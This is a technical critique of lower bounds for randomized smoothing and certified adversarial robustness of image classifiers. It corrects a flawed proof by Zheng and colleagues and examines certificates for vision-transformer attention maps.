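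The condition also shows which values of ε matter in practice. If the runner-up gets all the votes that the winner does not, a 90–10 vote requires ε below 0.53, and a 99–1 vote requires ε below 1.82. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies supports an ε of only about 5.2 at 99.9% confidence. Across this range, √ε changes by a factor of about three, a much smaller effect than the dimension can have.

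Zheng and colleagues argue from these two links that their assessment of noise very likely carries over to the older frameworks. The guarantees do carry over, since any noise that meets a D_MR budget also gives a PixelDP guarantee and a Rényi certificate. The lower bounds do not necessarily carry over, because D_MR robustness is sufficient but not necessary for a stable vote, so noise that exceeds the D_MR budget may still be certified another way.

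### Scoring noise by its largest coordinate

Zheng and colleagues score additive noise z by E‖z‖∞, the expected size of its largest coordinate. This equals the reconstruction error τ of the mechanism that outputs x + z. They measure the noise's magnitude because networks tend to lose accuracy as noise grows, and a guarantee is of little use if the classifier gets most unperturbed images wrong. They also state the privacy theorem in the ℓ∞ norm.

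The score is a rough proxy for lost accuracy. At a fixed σ, the noise level per pixel is the same for large and small images, but a large image has more chances of an extreme value. The expected largest noise coordinate is about 3.7σ for a CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours, d = 3,072) and about 4.6σ for an ImageNet picture (224 by 224, d = 150,528).

Two very different kinds of noise can also have the same score. On an ImageNet picture, Gaussian noise with a score of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.22 at a typical pixel. Noise drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] in every coordinate also has a score of 1, but its standard deviation is 0.58, so it disturbs a typical pixel almost three times as much.

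### The lower bounds

For p of at least 2 and a budget ε no larger than a constant, the paper states that additive noise which is D_MR-robust in the ℓp ball of radius r must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|_\infty \ \ge\ c\,\frac{r\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

where c is an unspecified positive constant. For the ℓ2 norm the exponent of d is zero, so the bound is of order r/√ε whatever the size of the image. For the ℓ∞ norm it is of order r√d/√ε. Intermediate norms fall in between: at p = 4 the dimension contributes d^(1/4), which is about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, compared with 55 and 388 for ℓ∞.

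The formal statements in the appendix also require the expected noise to be at most a constant and r to be at least a constant times d^(1/p). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, d^(1/p) is the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, so the theorem formally applies only to radii on at least that scale. These conditions come from a proof that applies Steinke and Ullman's theorem to a single record, a case the theorem does not cover. However, another argument gives the same rates.

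Zheng and colleagues call Gaussian noise an "appropriate" mechanism for every p ≥ 2, meaning that it is only slightly larger than the bound requires. They nevertheless conclude that smoothing as a whole is unsuited to high-dimensional data when p is above 2, because the bound itself grows with d.

### What Gaussian noise needs

For the ℓ2 norm, the budget formula ε = r²/(2σ²) requires σ = r/√(2ε). What remains is to bound the largest of d normal variables. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

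$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|_\infty} \le \mathbb{E}\,e^{\,t\|z\|_\infty} \le \sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left(e^{tz_i}+e^{-tz_i}\right) = 2d\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 log(2d))/σ gives E‖z‖∞ ≤ σ√(2 log(2d)). With the required σ, this upper bound is r√(log(2d)/ε), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(log d).

For larger p, one can place the ℓp ball inside an ℓ2 ball and use the same certificate. A vector of given ℓp norm is longest in ℓ2 when all its coordinates have the same size, so

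$$\|v\|_2 \le d^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\|v\|_p$$

For p ≥ 2, the ℓp ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r·d^(1/2−1/p). Replacing r by this larger radius multiplies σ and the expected noise by d^(1/2−1/p). The lower bound grows by the same factor, so the gap stays at √(log d). For ℓ∞ robustness, this requires σ = r√(d/(2ε)).

The authors regard this gap as small because √(log d) is 2.83 for CIFAR-10 and 3.45 for ImageNet. But the lower bound leaves its constant unspecified, so these values don't show that Gaussian noise is within a factor of 3.45 of the best possible. The gap also depends on how the noise is measured. The mean absolute noise per pixel, for example, is σ√(2/π), which has no logarithmic factor.

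### What the Exponential mechanism needs

Gaussian noise has a density that depends on the ℓ2 norm of z, so a natural candidate for ℓ∞ certificates is noise whose density depends on the ℓ∞ norm. Zheng and colleagues test the Exponential mechanism, with density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\|z\|_\infty/\sigma\right)$$

Here σ is a scale parameter, not the standard deviation. If the input moves by at most r in ℓ∞ norm, the triangle inequality limits the change in ‖z‖∞ to r, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(r/σ). The mechanism therefore satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter r/σ, which implies a D_MR budget of r²/(2σ²). This is the same formula as for Gaussian noise in the ℓ2 norm, so the mechanism looks like an exact ℓ∞ counterpart.

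The difference lies in how large the noise is for a given σ. The density is highest at z = 0, but there is very little volume near zero in high dimensions. The surface of a cube with half-width R has area proportional to R^(d−1), so the density of R = ‖z‖∞ is proportional to

$$R^{\,d-1}e^{-R/\sigma}$$

The largest coordinate follows a gamma distribution with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√d. For an ImageNet picture, the mean is 150,528σ and the standard deviation is about 388σ. Meeting a budget of ε through the formula above requires σ = r/√(2ε), so the expected noise is dr/√(2ε). This exceeds the ℓ∞ lower bound by a factor of order √d.

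A sharper analysis of the same noise would not remove that factor. When r is much smaller than σ, moving every pixel by r raises the log-density by r/σ about as often as it lowers it by the same amount, and the resulting divergence is already close to αr²/(2σ²). The linear growth in d also matches the theory of column averages, where pure privacy requires a factor of d and approximate privacy only √d. Steinke and Ullman used this same random-cube noise for pure privacy, and Zheng and colleagues adopt their sampling method. It draws the random radius from a gamma distribution with shape d + 1 and scale σ, and takes time proportional to d.

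| Norm | Lower bound | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | r/√ε | r√(log d)/√ε | Not assessed |
| ℓp, p ≥ 2 | r·d^(1/2−1/p)/√ε | r·d^(1/2−1/p)·√(log d)/√ε | Not assessed |
| ℓ∞ | r√d/√ε | r√(d log d)/√ε | rd/√ε |

All entries are expected ℓ∞ noise, up to constants.

### The rates in pixels

A common target for ℓ∞ certificates is a radius of 8/255, which lets an attacker change every colour value by eight brightness steps. For a 99–1 vote, the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies an ℓ2 radius of 2.326σ. To cover the ℓ∞ ball, this must reach its corners, which lie at an ℓ2 distance of (8/255)√d, so

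$$\sigma = \frac{(8/255)\sqrt{d}}{2.326}$$

Using the Exponential mechanism's pure guarantee directly is fairer than going through the D_MR budget. The argument behind the Laplace certificate of Li and colleagues also applies to this mechanism, and it gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of 3.91σ for this vote.

| Noise needed for ℓ∞ radius 8/255, pixels in [0, 1] | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
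| ℓ2 distance to a corner of the ball | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian: standard deviation per pixel | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian: expected largest coordinate | 2.8 | 24 |
| Exponential: standard deviation per pixel | 14 | 700 |
| Exponential: expected largest coordinate | 25 | 1,200 |

Cohen and colleagues standardize their data using pixel standard deviations of about 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.23 for ImageNet. The Gaussian noise is therefore almost 4 times as large as the standard deviation of the pixels in CIFAR-10 and 23 times as large in ImageNet. The largest σ in their ImageNet results is 1.00, at which they certify 12% of test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 3. That radius covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2/255.

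An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the Gaussian noise grows by a factor of √49 = 7, from 0.75 to 5.2. A classifier can undo this increase by averaging each 7-by-7 block, as in the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues, which gives a 32-by-32 picture with noise of 0.75. The larger picture therefore need not lose seven times as much information. Averaging cannot increase the largest change to a pixel, so the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged too. The larger noise does reduce accuracy when the class depends on fine detail that averaging removes.

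### What the experiments measured

Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on 500 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their base classifiers were a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one, ResNet-50, for ImageNet. They trained some on noisy pictures, as Cohen and colleagues had, and others with a method that also attacks the smoothed classifier during training. To certify each picture, they drew 1,000 noisy copies for CIFAR-10 or 10,000 for ImageNet. They then found a radius at which certified accuracy was between 40% and 60%, which they considered reasonably good.

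The last column of the table takes the measured CIFAR-10 radius and applies the predicted rate to it.

| Noise and norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Predicted rate | ImageNet radius expected from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ2 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 1/√(log d) | 0.28 |
| Gaussian, ℓ∞ | 0.006 | 0.0011 | 1/√(d log d) | 0.0007 |
| Exponential, ℓ∞ | 0.00015 | 0.000007 | 1/d | 0.000003 |

The paper concludes that the results verify the predicted rates. The ℓ2 radii are close to the predictions, but the ImageNet radius is more than 50% above the prediction for Gaussian noise in ℓ∞ and more than twice the prediction for the Exponential mechanism.

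Two datasets would be weak evidence even if all three rows agreed. The theory doesn't specify the constant in each rate, so the first dataset has to set it, leaving a single comparison. The datasets also differ in much more than dimension. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, and the networks are different. ImageNet also has ten times as many noisy copies, which tightens its confidence limits and so lengthens its provable radii. Larger images can also tolerate more noise, which may explain why both ℓ∞ results on ImageNet beat the prediction.

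The band from 40% to 60% is wide enough to hide the ℓ2 effect completely. On ImageNet with σ = 0.50, Cohen and colleagues certified 57% of images at radius 0 and 46% at radius 0.5, so every radius from 0 to 0.5 falls within the band. Zheng and colleagues' ImageNet figures are also loose. Their algorithm divides the ℓ2 radius by √d to get the Gaussian ℓ∞ radius, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0011 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, but they report 0.29.

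That division also largely determines the ℓ∞ result. If a CIFAR-10 classifier and an ImageNet classifier have the same ℓ2 radius, the algorithm reports ℓ∞ radii that differ by exactly a factor of seven, compared with the measured factor of 5.5.

For the ℓ2 norm, neither the Rényi radius nor that of Cohen and colleagues depends on d, so for a given σ and vote, the radius is the same for images of any size. The predicted decline by a factor of 1/√(log d) appears only if σ is lowered on larger images to keep the expected largest coordinate of the noise constant. In the accuracy comparison that Zheng and colleagues report, however, the ImageNet models use twice the σ of the CIFAR-10 models. With σ = 0.50 on both datasets, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 22% of CIFAR-10 images, which is evidence against a decline at equal noise.

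The comparison between the two kinds of noise is more convincing. Gaussian noise gave an ℓ∞ radius 40 times as large as the Exponential mechanism did on CIFAR-10, and about 157 times as large on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from the certificate, because the algorithm uses the D_MR budget, which gives 1.91σ at a 99–1 vote, while the pure guarantee gives 3.91σ. That explains only a factor of about two, and the gap widens with dimension, as the theory predicts.

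Gaussian noise also performed fairly well compared with methods built for the ℓ∞ norm. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the D_MR certificate reached 42.4% certified accuracy and the certificate of Cohen and colleagues reached 47.0%. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer of a network can take, reached 50.0%, and a method based on convex relaxation reached 53.9%. On ImageNet at radius 1/255, the two smoothing certificates reached 24.6% and 27.4%. The table has no ImageNet results for the other two methods.

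None of these measurements tests the lower bounds, which are supported only by their proof. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot verify the bounds because nobody knows whether any mechanism attains them. Even a mechanism that did surprisingly well would be hard to count as a counterexample while the constant c is unspecified.

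## Checking the proof: where it fails and how the bound can be restored

The proof of Zheng and colleagues' lower bounds, in the appendix of their paper, contains a wrong step. The proof works inside a cube so small that a mechanism that ignores its input can have error below the bound. The bounds still hold, up to constants, for any mechanism that accepts every point in d-dimensional space, and a short argument with a larger cube proves this.

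### The published argument

For the ℓ2 norm, the proof has five steps:

1. **Restrict the inputs.** Keep only the corners of a cube, which are the inputs whose coordinates are all either 0 or a = r/(2√d). Opposite corners are a√d = r/2 apart, so the robustness guarantee covers every pair of corners.
2. **Clip the outputs.** Replace any output coordinate below 0 by 0 and any above a by a. The true value is 0 or a, so clipping never increases the error, and post-processing preserves the guarantee.
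3. **Convert the guarantee.** Treat each corner as a dataset with one record. A D_MR budget of ε then implies differential privacy with parameters ε + 2√(ε log(1/δ)) and δ.
4. **Apply the theorem on column averages with n = 1.** First rescale the cube to side 1. The factor √log(1/δ) in the theorem cancels the one in the converted parameter, which leaves τ ≥ c√(d/ε).
5. **Return to the original scale.** Multiplying by a = r/(2√d) gives τ ≥ cr/(2√ε).

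For a general norm, the cube has side r/(2d^(1/p)), and the other steps are the same.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are sound. Step 4 applies the theorem to a dataset of one record, which the theorem's conditions exclude. A simple example shows that the conclusion is also false.

### An output that ignores the input

Consider a mechanism that always outputs the centre of the cube, with every coordinate equal to a/2. Its output is the same for all inputs, so the divergence is zero and it meets any budget. Every corner differs from the centre by a/2 in each coordinate, so the error is

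$$\tau = \frac{a}{2} = \frac{r}{4\sqrt d}$$

The intermediate theorem for the small cube gives the lower bound τ ≥ cr/√ε, which is false for any fixed constant c once d exceeds ε/(16c²). For an ImageNet picture with r = 1, the cube has side 0.0013, a third of one brightness step, and the blank output has an error of 0.0006. The claimed bound at ε = 1 is c, which does not shrink as d grows. For other norms as well, the claimed bound is 4c√(d/ε) times the blank output's error.

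The proof fails because the theorem, as Zheng and colleagues quote it, applies only when the error τ is at most 1/10. It can rule out errors that small, but it cannot show that every mechanism has an error of order √(d/ε). Step 4 therefore shows at most that the error exceeds a tenth of the cube's side, which is r/(20√d). Even a tenth is too large, because Steinke and Ullman's limit is 1/20 for zeros and ones.

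The blank output does not contradict the main theorem about additive noise, because it does not have the form x + z with z independent of x, and its error grows without limit as inputs move away from the cube. Zheng and colleagues note in a footnote that their clipped mechanism may no longer have this form. If the proof drops both the additive form and the inputs outside the cube, the error need not be large.

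The revised version of the paper adds the condition that r is at least of order d^(1/p), but still requires the expected noise to be at most a constant. Under these conditions, the claimed bound is at least of order √(d/ε). For large d, this exceeds the permitted noise, so the theorem covers no mechanisms.

### A wider cube

To force a large error, the cube must be wide enough that even its centre is far from every corner. Its corners are then more than r apart, but the group property still limits the divergence between them. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* applies the same idea to column averages, using a dataset of n copies of one random row. Here the number of steps between two images replaces the number of copies.

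Suppose that M accepts every point in d-dimensional space and is D_MR-robust with budget ε in the ℓp ball of radius r. It need not be additive. Take a cube with corners whose coordinates are all 0 or s, where

$$s = \frac{k\,r}{d^{1/p}}$$

for a whole number k. Opposite corners are k radii apart, so one can go from any corner to any other in k equal steps of length at most r. By the group property, the divergence between the two outputs is at most k²εα at every order α, and in the limit at order 1 it is at most k²ε. Let k be the largest whole number for which k²ε ≤ d/2.

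If one of the 2^d corners is chosen at random, identifying it takes d log 2, or about 0.69d, nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The mutual information I between the corner and the output measures how much the output reveals about the corner. It is at most the average order-1 divergence between the outputs for two random corners, and therefore at most d/2. Since this is less than 0.69d, the output does not contain enough information to identify the corner reliably.

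Fano's inequality makes this precise. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain how to use it to turn a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Any method of guessing the corner from the output satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{wrong corner}] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{d\log 2} \ \ge\ 1 - 0.722 - \frac{1}{d}$$

For d ≥ 13, the right-hand side is at least 1/5.

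We can guess the corner by rounding each output coordinate to 0 or s, whichever is nearer. This guess is right whenever every coordinate is off by less than s/2. So with probability at least 1/5, some coordinate is off by at least s/2, and by Markov's inequality the expected largest error is at least s/10. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) also uses Markov's inequality to get from a probability of error to an expected distance.

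Rounding k down to a whole number reduces it by at most half as long as ε ≤ d/2. This gives

$$\tau \ \ge\ \frac{s}{10} \ \ge\ \frac{r\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{29\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

The bound has the rates that Zheng and colleagues claimed for every p ≥ 2. It holds without an upper limit on the error or a lower limit on r, and for budgets up to d/2. For additive noise, τ is the expected largest coordinate of z. For other mechanisms, the bound applies to the average error over the corners, so at least one input has an error no smaller than the bound.

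For an ImageNet image with r = 1 in the ℓ2 norm and ε = 1, k is 274 and the cube has side 0.71, 548 times that of the published cube.

### Constants and typical pixels

A slightly smaller cube gives a better constant. If k²ε is at most d/4 instead of d/2, the probability of a wrong corner rises to about 0.64. In high dimensions the bound becomes

$$\tau \ \ge\ 0.16\,\frac{r\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

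The expected largest coordinate of Gaussian noise is about 16 times the bound for CIFAR-10 and 20 times the bound for ImageNet, in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2. Part of this gap is the factor of order √(log d) between the two rates, and the rest comes from constants.

The cube also limits how accurate the output can be at a typical pixel. The coordinates of a random corner are independent, so the information the output reveals about each one adds up to at most the total of d/4 nats. Guessing a coordinate correctly with probability 1 − q requires at least log 2 − h(q) nats, where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). With an average of at most 1/4 nat per coordinate, rounding must get at least 16% of the coordinates wrong on average.

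Each wrong coordinate is off by at least s/2. In units of r·d^(1/2−1/p)/√ε, the mean absolute error per pixel is therefore at least 0.04, and the root-mean-square error is at least 0.10. Gaussian noise has a mean absolute value of 0.56 in the same units, so its mean absolute error is within a factor of 14 of the best possible in any high dimension.

For p below 2, the exponent 1/2 − 1/p is negative, so the bound tends to zero as d grows. Zheng and colleagues therefore conclude that it is useful only for p ≥ 2. But if we vary only 13 coordinates and keep the rest fixed, the bound is of order r/√ε for every p between 1 and 2, whatever the size of the image.

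### Using the privacy theorem with many records

The theorem on column averages can also prove the bound if the dataset has many rows. We add up the n rows of a table of zeros and ones, multiply the totals by r/d^(1/p), and give the result to M as an image. Changing one person's row changes each total by at most 1, so it moves the image by at most r in ℓp norm. The output of M therefore has the same budget ε with respect to one person's data.

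Dividing the output by nr/d^(1/p) turns it into estimates of the column averages with error τd^(1/p)/(nr). When one puts this error into the theorem, n appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

$$\tau \ \ge\ c\,\frac{r\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

Here n can be large enough to satisfy the theorem's conditions. An n of order √(d/ε) brings the error of the averages below 1/20, unless τ already exceeds the bound.

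This approach works only for small budgets. The theorem requires δ to be well below 1/n and the converted privacy parameter, about 2√(ε log(1/δ)), to stay below a constant. Together, these conditions require ε to be at most of order 1/log(d/ε). The budgets that matter for image classifiers range from about 0.5 to 5, so the argument from Fano's inequality is more useful.

### Pixels between 0 and 1

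Real images occupy only part of d-dimensional space. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no bound that holds for every mechanism can exceed ½, because a mechanism can always output ½ everywhere.

In the proof, the cube must now fit inside the range of the pixels, so s can be at most 1. With ε = 1 and k²ε ≤ d/2, the cube reaches that size at these radii:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
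| ℓ∞ | 6.5 brightness steps | 0.9 brightness steps |

Beyond these radii, the error can still rise towards ½, but it can no longer grow in proportion to r or √d.

The common ℓ∞ target of 8/255 is well past this point for ImageNet. A 99–1 vote requires ε below 1.82. Crossing the pixel range takes 32 steps of 8/255, so the output carries at most 32² × 1.82 ≈ 1,860 nats of information about the input. That is about 2,700 bits, but identifying a random corner of the cube takes 150,528. Any guess of the corner from the output is therefore wrong with probability at least 98%, and the expected largest error is at least 0.49. For CIFAR-10, the best choice of cube gives an expected largest error of at least 0.20.

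So by Zheng and colleagues' score, no mechanism can do noticeably better on ImageNet than a uniform grey picture. This does not rule out classification, since naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits and each noisy copy may carry up to 2,700. The random corners are also unlike photographs because each colour value is 0 or 1 independently of its neighbours, so averaging nearby pixels can't recover anything. A mechanism that is not simply additive could have a large error on the corners and a much smaller one on photographs.

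Additive noise gets no benefit from the cap. Its distribution is the same at every input, and for r ≤ 1 every change in the ball is the difference between two images in the pixel range. A guarantee on that range therefore extends to the whole space, and the uncapped bound applies. For ImageNet at 8/255 and ε = 1.82, any additive noise must have an expected largest coordinate of at least 1.4. Clipping the noisy image to [0, 1] reduces the error to at most 1 but adds no information about the original.

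### A second proof, for the variance

For additive noise, a different argument gives almost exact constants when the budget is small. It uses only the Rényi divergence of order 2, which a D_MR budget of ε limits to 2ε. This divergence equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the mean under Q of (P/Q − 1)². The budget therefore implies

$$\chi^2 \le e^{2\varepsilon} - 1$$

The Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins inequality connects χ² to the variance. Let Q be the distribution of the output at x and P its distribution at x + v. For any vector of weights w, the change moves the mean of the weighted sum w·M(x) by w·v. One can write this difference in means as an average under Q, where Y is the output and m its mean:

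$$w\cdot v = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\,w\cdot(Y-m)\left(\frac{P(Y)}{Q(Y)}-1\right)\right]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (w·v)² is at most χ² times the variance of w·z. Therefore, if a change moves the mean far but barely alters the distribution, the variance must be large.

Considering a change of r in one pixel shows only that the pixel's noise has variance at least r²/(e^(2ε) − 1), which doesn't depend on d. The dimension matters when all the pixels change together, because someone who knows the pattern of changes can look for it by combining all d noisy pixels, and the noise must still be large enough to hide it.

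Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. Choosing the best weights for a given v turns the inequality into

$$v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v \le e^{2\varepsilon}-1$$

Now let each coordinate of v be +r or −r at random, which is allowed under ℓ∞ robustness. On average, the terms that involve two different coordinates cancel, and the left-hand side becomes r² times the trace of Σ⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries. The traces of Σ and Σ⁻¹ multiply to at least d², again by Cauchy-Schwarz. Dividing the trace of Σ by d gives the mean variance per pixel:

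$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}(z_i) \ \ge\ \frac{d\,r^2}{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}$$

Gaussian noise needs a variance of dr²/(2ε) for the same guarantee. When ε is small, e^(2ε) − 1 is close to 2ε, so no additive noise can have a noticeably smaller mean variance. For general p ≥ 2, both expressions are multiplied by d^(−2/p), so the comparison is the same.

The next table gives the standard deviation per pixel for ℓ∞ robustness in high dimensions, as a multiple of r√d. The votes are the ones each budget supports under the Rényi certificate.

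| Budget ε | Lower bound, Fano | Lower bound, Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.13 | 2.24 |
| 0.53 (90–10 vote) | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 1.82 (99–1 vote) | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 5.2 (unanimous vote of 100,000) | 0.044 | 0.0055 | 0.31 |

At a 90–10 vote, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise is within a third of the best possible. At a 99–1 vote, the two differ by a factor of three. The variance bound then falls exponentially, and above a budget of about 2.8, Fano's inequality gives the stronger result.

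A lower bound on the variance is also weaker than one on the expected error, because noise that is usually small but occasionally enormous can have a large variance and a small expected magnitude. Fano's inequality shows that such noise cannot beat the rates.

### The same inequality in private learning

Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, use the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins inequality to protect training data. Their attacker sees a trained model, knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct the missing record. If the training algorithm has an order-2 Rényi divergence of at most ε when that record changes, any unbiased reconstruction of a number between 0 and D has variance at least

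$$\frac{D^2}{4\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}$$

For a value between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, this is a variance of 391, or a standard deviation of almost 20. The factor of 4 arises because a record in the middle of the range can move only D/2 in either direction. An input to randomized smoothing can move by the full r in either direction, so the noise bound doesn't have this factor.

Guo and colleagues change one coordinate of the record at a time, so their bound on the mean squared error per coordinate does not grow with d. But their privacy guarantee covers changes to the whole record, and for a record at the middle of its range, the random-sign argument would multiply their bound by d. They show that the bound is within a factor of 4 of the true error for Gaussian noise when D is small, but their example has only one coordinate, so the missing factor of d is 1.

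Their full theorem also covers biased reconstructions. It multiplies the variance term by the square of the rate at which the mean estimate changes with the record, then adds the squared bias. For a constant estimate, the first term is zero and all the error is bias. For the same reason, the variance bound does not apply to the blank output, while the argument from Fano's inequality makes no assumption about bias.

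Guo and colleagues avoid the exponential loss at large ε by proving a second bound from Fisher information, which is the limit of χ² for very small changes. That bound does not carry over to D_MR robustness, because a noise density with tiny, rapid ripples can have very high Fisher information even though its divergence stays small at every distance up to r.

Nikolov and Tang (2023), in *General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation*, apply the inequality to every weighted sum of the outputs, as in the variance proof above. They show that under zero-concentrated differential privacy, no unbiased mechanism for estimating a dataset's mean can have much less error than adding the best Gaussian noise, whatever the dataset. The result does not extend to biased mechanisms, and they point to some that have far less error on datasets of moderate size when estimating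 averages of products of several columns.

They also extend the result to approximate privacy, where χ² can be infinite. Their proof alters one of the two output distributions to make χ² finite, and shows that this barely moves the mean unless one of the original variances is huge. The theorem requires ε to be below a constant and δ to be below constant multiples of both 1/n and ε²/d². It sets no lower limit on n, so it covers datasets with a single record.

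For zero-mean additive noise that satisfies (ε, δ)-PixelDP in the ℓ∞ ball of radius r, the theorem implies that the root-mean-square size of its largest coordinate is at least of order r√d/ε. Zheng and colleagues needed a theorem of this kind in step 4. It would not have fixed their proof as written, because clipping the outputs biases the mechanism, but it applies directly to the noise before clipping.

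## Stable attention maps in vision transformers

Many image models produce a heat map that marks the parts of the picture behind a prediction. Like the class label, the heat map should stay stable under small changes to the input, but an attacker can often change it without changing the predicted class. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used randomized smoothing to stabilize the heat maps of vision transformers. They also adapted the lower bounds of Zheng and colleagues to argue that Gaussian noise is nearly the best choice. The noise level they give as sufficient is essentially right, but both lower bounds are false as stated.

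A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. Its attention modules compute weights for the patches, and people often read these weights as a measure of how much each patch mattered. The model that Hu and colleagues use cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

### What has to stay the same

Readers of a heat map mostly look at its brightest parts, so the definition compares only the k patches with the highest weights in each map. The top-k overlap of two maps is the fraction of these patches that they share. If k is 20 and the maps share 16 of their top patches, the overlap is 0.8, regardless of how each map ranks those patches.

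Hu and colleagues call an attention module faithful if two conditions hold for all inputs x and x′ within distance r of each other:

- The top-k overlap of the two heat maps is at least β.
- The Rényi divergence between the two distributions of predicted classes, at one chosen order α, is at most γ.

The condition on predictions is needed because two maps can rank the patches identically but give them very different weights, which can change the predicted class. The budget γ applies at a single order. A D_MR budget of ε is stricter, since it requires a divergence of at most εα at every order α.

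Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, object that this definition of "faithful" covers only stability, and they would call a model that meets it "robust" instead. In other work on explanations, "faithful" usually means that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A module that gives every image the same heat map and class satisfies the stability definition perfectly, but its heat map doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

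### Where the top-k argument comes from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave the argument for the heat map in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*. They make many noisy copies of an image and compute a heat map for each. In each map, they replace every pixel's score with a number that depends only on its rank, then average the maps. The numbers for the ranks, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, are non-negative and add up to 1.

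Liu and colleagues use an inequality for sums of powers to show that the averaged map is stable, but post-processing gives a shorter proof. A random procedure can take the map from one noisy image, pick rank j with probability v_j, and output the pixel with that rank. It outputs each pixel with probability equal to that pixel's weight in the averaged map. Since the procedure only processes the noisy image, the divergence between the averaged maps at x and x′ cannot exceed the divergence between the noisy images.

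What remains is to find how far the weights must move before too many of the top k change. Let w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … be the weights in the averaged map, which add up to 1. To push the overlap below β, an attacker must replace at least k₀ = ⌊(1 − β)k⌋ + 1 of the top k entries. It takes the least divergence to replace the k₀ lowest entries in the top k with the k₀ highest entries outside it. Let S be this set of 2k₀ entries. Any map w′ with that many replacements satisfies

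$$D_\alpha(w'\|w) \ge -\log\Big(2k_0\,m + \sum_{i\notin S} w_i\Big), \qquad m^{1-\alpha} = \frac{1}{2k_0}\sum_{i\in S} w_i^{1-\alpha}$$

For k = 1, S contains only the leader and the runner-up, and the result reduces to Li and colleagues' lemma on the top class. The proof is similar. In the closest map w′, all the entries in S are tied.

Heat maps usually have much smaller certified radii than class votes because their weight is spread over many patches. Suppose 20 of the 196 patches share half the weight equally and the other 176 share the rest equally, so each top patch has almost nine times the weight of each remaining patch. Keeping an overlap of at least 0.8 with k = 20 allows at most four patches to change, so k₀ = 5. The certified radius is largest as the Rényi order approaches 1, where m becomes the geometric mean of the weights in S, 0.0084. The required divergence is then 0.056,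 and Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.34σ, compared with 1.91σ for a 99–1 class vote under the same kind of certificate.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies, separately for each pixel, whether it stays among the top K% of the map, so each noisy copy of the image gives a yes or no result. If a patch is in the top group for 99% of noisy copies, the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies that it stays there for a majority of copies under any change to the image of size up to 2.33σ, however close its average weight is to that of its neighbours.

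### An ℓ∞ certificate that seems to avoid the dimension

The certificate of Liu and colleagues is sound for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 changes. They also offer an ℓ∞ certificate that appears to avoid the usual factor of √d. It uses generalized Gaussian noise, whose density falls like exp(−|z|^b) in each coordinate. They set b = 10 in their experiments.

The proof derives the divergence for a single coordinate and then substitutes the norm of the whole change, as if the image had only one coordinate. This is valid for Gaussian noise, because the total divergence depends only on the Euclidean length of the change. For b = 10, each of the d coordinates contributes a term proportional to the square of its own change, and these terms add up.

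In their main setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an attacker may change each value by 8/256. Their formula gives a divergence of about 3.1 at order 1, but the true divergence is about 27,600 if every value in a 224 by 224 colour image rises by 8/256. Averaging all the noisy values reveals the change, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.00026 and rises by 121 times that amount. A method that draws one heat map for bright images and another for dark ones could therefore give a completely different averaged map after the change, even though the certificate is supposed to hold for every base method.

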